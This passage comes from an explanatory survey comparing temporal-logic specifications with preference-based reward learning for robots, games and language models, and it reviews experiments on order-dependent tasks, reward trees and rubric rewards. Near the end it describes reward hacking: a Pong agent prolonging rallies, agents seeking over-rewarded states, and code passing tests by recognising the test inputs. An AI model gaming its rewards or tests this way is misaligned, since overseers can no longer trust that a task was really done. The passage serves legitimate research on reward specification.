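In simulation, this method outperformed standard active preference learning by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one setting where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and the teacher had neglected two features.

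Twelve people then tried the coffee task under four conditions, making ten comparisons for each neglected feature in each condition. Both the targeted questions and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also reduced the participants' workload. But the researchers gave the software the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when that list is wrong.

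Concentrating on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. An answer about the distance to the person doesn't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. Some participants noticed this, and one preferred to balance the features without guidance.

### What people need to know and how much work they do

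A person who compares clips only has to recognise good behaviour, not describe it. The contractors in the 2017 experiments were unfamiliar with the algorithm and read one or two sentences about each task. Someone who writes a formula needs a vocabulary, working detectors and enough logic to avoid the errors that even trained people often make. Shah and colleagues, who taught a robot to set a table, call languages like LTL "often unwieldy for the average user".

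The number of questions depends heavily on how much an engineer has prepared.

| Study | What engineers supplied | What each person did |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | no hand-made features | up to 5,500 comparisons per game, shared among contractors |
| Merker and colleagues, coffee task | a list of features and a diagnosis of the neglected one | 10 comparisons per neglected feature |
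| Shah and colleagues, table setting | propositions and templates for clauses | 2 demonstrations and 3 yes-or-no answers |
| Wilde and colleagues, transport robot | a map and several types of rule | 10 to 38 drawn rules and up to 20 comparisons |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the studies that needed few questions all started from a human-made list of what could matter, which serves much the same purpose as a vocabulary of propositions. Someone who already has detectors for *coffee*, *office* and *decoration* can write the coffee formula in one line, whereas L* needed 61 membership queries for the same task, not counting the queries used to confirm the result.

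### Tasks with a fixed order

The preference formula adds up the rewards of individual steps, so it can't represent the coffee task if the network sees only the agent's current square. Take two runs:

- corridor, coffee station, corridor, office
- corridor, office, corridor, coffee station

Both runs contain the same squares equally often, so R₁ equals R₂ whatever reward the network assigns to each square. The predicted probability is therefore 0.5, however many times a person prefers the first run.

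The network could tell the runs apart if its input showed a cup in the agent's hand. Christiano and colleagues also mention that the reward model could be a recurrent network, which processes a whole sequence. But if clips last only one to two seconds, a person who sees the agent entering the office can't tell whether it fetched coffee a minute earlier. In their experiments, longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so the person had to watch more footage to provide the same amount of information.

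A formula or reward machine directly specifies the order of two visits, however many steps separate them. Preference comparisons can also convey order if the software uses them to infer an automaton instead of a reward for single steps, as Rahmani and Fu do.

### Tasks that are hard to define

Comparisons work better for a backflip. One could introduce the propositions *upright* and *upside_down* and write

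F(upright ∧ F(upside_down ∧ F upright))

but a robot that falls on its head and gets up again satisfies this formula. STL could add limits on height, rotation and time, and each addition would exclude some bad flips. The author would still have to work out what separates a good flip from a clumsy one, which most people can see but few can express in numbers.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They taught another robot to move forward on one leg using 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the results don't show that outsiders could have taught the same behaviour as quickly.

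People also care about qualities that an existing reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The test was small, and the volunteers could see each clip's score, which may have influenced other answers. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to runs with nearly the same return. Some of these differences may reflect style and others may be noise, and a score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

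### Reading a learned reward

A neural reward model has no clauses that a person could check. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) replaces the network with a decision tree. Each branching point tests one measurement, such as whether the agent is within a certain distance of the goal, and each leaf, where a branch ends, gives a reward. The software first estimates the quality of whole runs from comparisons between them. It then sets the reward at each leaf to the average estimated quality of the runs that passed through it, weighted by how long each run stayed there.

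They tested the method on four tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, about an hour of human time. When 62 people compared existing recordings, the trees worked well for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but failed for driving a car to a goal and navigating a maze with lava.

The tree for the car correctly gave the highest reward near the goal, but it also penalised the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor, and inside that corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, and in most of the successful recordings it drove straight ahead. The software had therefore treated staying in the corridor as part of the task, much as a robot that learns from demonstrations can treat a habit as a requirement.

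Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared improved trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 comparisons that a program answered. They measured lost performance on a scale where 0 means as good as training on the true reward and 1 means as bad as random behaviour. The median loss was between 0.04 and 0.12 with trees and between −0.03 and 0.01 with networks. The trees had about 20 leaves.

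In one task, an aircraft had to follow another without flying too low. The tree gave a low reward when the aircraft flew below the correct altitude limit, and the researchers traced this to 49 comparisons, all of which favoured the run that stayed above the limit. They also traced one leaf's undeservedly high reward for being far from the other aircraft to a single time step from one good run.

In both papers, the researchers read the trees themselves. The capture-the-flag experiments suggest that other people might not find such mistakes as easily. A tree that scores single steps also has the same difficulty as a network in capturing the order of events, unless its measurements include something like the state of an automaton.

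### Repairing a mistake

Someone who discovers that the coffee formula lacks "always" can add the operator G and retrain the agent. The change has a known meaning and doesn't alter the other clauses. Finding the mistake is harder, as the experiments on checking showed.

In Bewley and colleagues' simulations, the performance of both tree and network reward models did not drop noticeably until more than about 20% of the answers were wrong. By contrast, a single wrong answer was enough to make L* go wrong.

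A systematic gap in a learned reward model takes more work to repair than one in a formal specification, because there is no clause to edit. Bewley and Lecue found such a gap when one person compared landings while the agent was still training. They stopped updating the reward after 100 training runs, and the resulting reward tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed. The agent learned to descend fast and crash. They started again and spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, so the person could react to the crashes. The new tree penalised descending too fast, and the landings became softer.

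With a tree, a designer could also change the reward at a leaf by hand. But the software would overwrite that change the next time it rebuilt the tree, unless it also received comparisons that supported the change.

### Moving to another environment

The same formula describes the coffee task on any floor where the detectors work. Numerical rewards can be harder to reuse, as in Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' lava example. But detectors trained on images from one office may fail in another, so reusing the formula may still require new detectors.

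A reward model can depend on features of the original environment that are irrelevant to the task. The tree for the car would have been different if the car had started facing in other directions. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to stay level with other cars in the racing game *Enduro*, and changes in the background confused it. Their paper doesn't separate the reward network's errors from the policy's in this case, but both networks saw the same images.

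### How each approach fails

A formula fails where a clause or a proposition is missing, whereas a reward model goes wrong in situations that its training comparisons didn't cover. The model still assigns rewards in those situations, and the agent may seek out the ones where the reward is too high.

Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program with access to the true score had answered the comparisons, so human error can't explain the result. The early clips presumably showed an unskilled agent that often missed the ball and rarely scored. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduced the problem, because the later comparisons also covered what the agent had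 learned to do.

People who compare clips can notice a broken vase even if no one has defined a proposition for it, but only if a clip shows one. In 700 comparisons they see 1,400 clips. If 1% of clips contain a broken vase, they will see about 14. If one clip in 10,000 does, the chance that they see any is about 13%. A formula with the clause G ¬decoration, which forbids breaking decorations, is violated the first time the agent breaks a vase.

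### Rankings from an automaton

*RLAF* combines the two approaches by letting an automaton answer the comparisons. The software scores each run with

score = wₛ · (subgoals completed in the right order) − w_d · (distance to the next subgoal),

where wₛ is much larger than w_d. In the coffee task, an agent that has coffee and stops two steps from the office beats one that has coffee and stops five steps away, and both beat an agent without coffee. The score only determines which of two runs is better. A network then learns a reward from these rankings, with the automaton state as part of its input, so it avoids the problem with order. In the static version, the network learns once from random runs. In the dynamic version, the software alternates between improving the policy and ranking new runs.

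This is meant to spare people the choice of reward values. The experiments covered six environments:

- four gridworlds of 5×5 to 8×8 squares, in which the agent forges a sword, defeats a dragon, crafts tools or builds a bridge;
- a mountain course on which a car with limited energy collects items;
- a warehouse robot whose state consists of 12 numbers.

The baselines included a hand-written reward, a reward machine and a method that derives shaped rewards from LTL. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the four gridworlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. On the mountain course and in the warehouse, both versions did better than every baseline.

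The paper presents these results mainly as learning curves, but it gives numbers for a separate test of the ranking in the dragon world, where runs were scored by how valuable each automaton transition is. Across 200 runs, the score correlated at 0.87 with the reward earned and at 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed. In another test, agents that continued from the end of runs with above-median scores finished the task 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest. The transition values came from a teacher agent that had already learned the task in a simpler environment with ordinary rewards, so this version doesn't avoid numerical rewards altogether.

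The comparison with the baselines is also uneven. The ranking uses the distance to the next subgoal, while the reward-machine baseline, as described, rewards only completed subgoals and gives a small penalty for each step. The paper also gives two different sets of reward values for that baseline. For the LTL baseline, the printed formula gives higher potentials to states further from completion, but the text describes the opposite. *RLAF* therefore doesn't establish that learning from rankings is better than using the automaton directly. A fairer test would give the reward machine the same distances through potential-based shaping.

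Turning the automaton into a learned reward also gives up control over the size of each reward. Take the floor with a safe delivery in 20 steps and a shortcut that delivers in nine steps half the time and breaks a vase the other half. Suppose the rankings put deliveries first, unfinished runs second and broken vases last. The following rewards both agree with them:

| Reward for a delivery | Reward for a broken vase | Safe route | Shortcut | Best policy |
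|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | shortcut |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | safe route |

The rankings don't determine which of these rewards the network learns. The paper's proof that the learned policy is nearly optimal assumes that the learned returns are close to the true ones for most runs. Rankings alone can't guarantee this, because they fix the order of the returns but not their size.

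Readers of the automaton can no longer see the reward it leads to, and if they correct a transition, the software has to produce new rankings and retrain the network. They can still check the trained agent's runs against the original automaton, which isn't possible with a reward model that people trained directly.

### Rubrics and programs that check answers

Developers also train language models on human comparisons between answers to the same request. Nobody can write a temporal formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but developers can use more explicit rewards for some parts of such tasks.

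For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run tests on the code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero this way and released it in January 2025. It avoided neural reward models because a language model can learn to exploit them. A checking program is an explicit specification of the result, and people can read and edit it. But it usually places no conditions on how the language model produces that result. As with a formula that is missing a clause, the specification can then be met without doing the task. For example, code that recognises the test inputs can pass by returning the expected outputs.

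For other requests, Gunjal and others used written lists of criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), and a second language model judged the answers against them. A rubric for medical advice might require that the answer

- tells the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days;
- explains the treatment clearly.

The first criterion is close to a proposition because most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. The second leaves the judge to decide what "clearly" means. A rubric is therefore only partly an explicit specification. People can see which criteria count and add a missing one, but the reward still depends on a neural network's judgement, as it does when a formula uses a learned labelling function.

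### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have had the same people convey the same tasks through both formal specifications and preference comparisons. The evidence for each criterion comes from different people, tasks and measures of success. Rani and colleagues compared two formats with the same people, but the formats were goals and numerical rewards.

Wilde and colleagues came closest, but their comparisons only revised traffic rules that each person had already drawn, so the study doesn't show how well comparisons would have worked alone. The rules also didn't concern the order of events.

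A direct comparison would have to count the work of defining propositions and building detectors, or it would understate the effort a formula takes. It would also need tasks suited to each approach, such as a delivery in a fixed order for formulas and a graceful movement for learned reward models, because the choice of task can favor either one.
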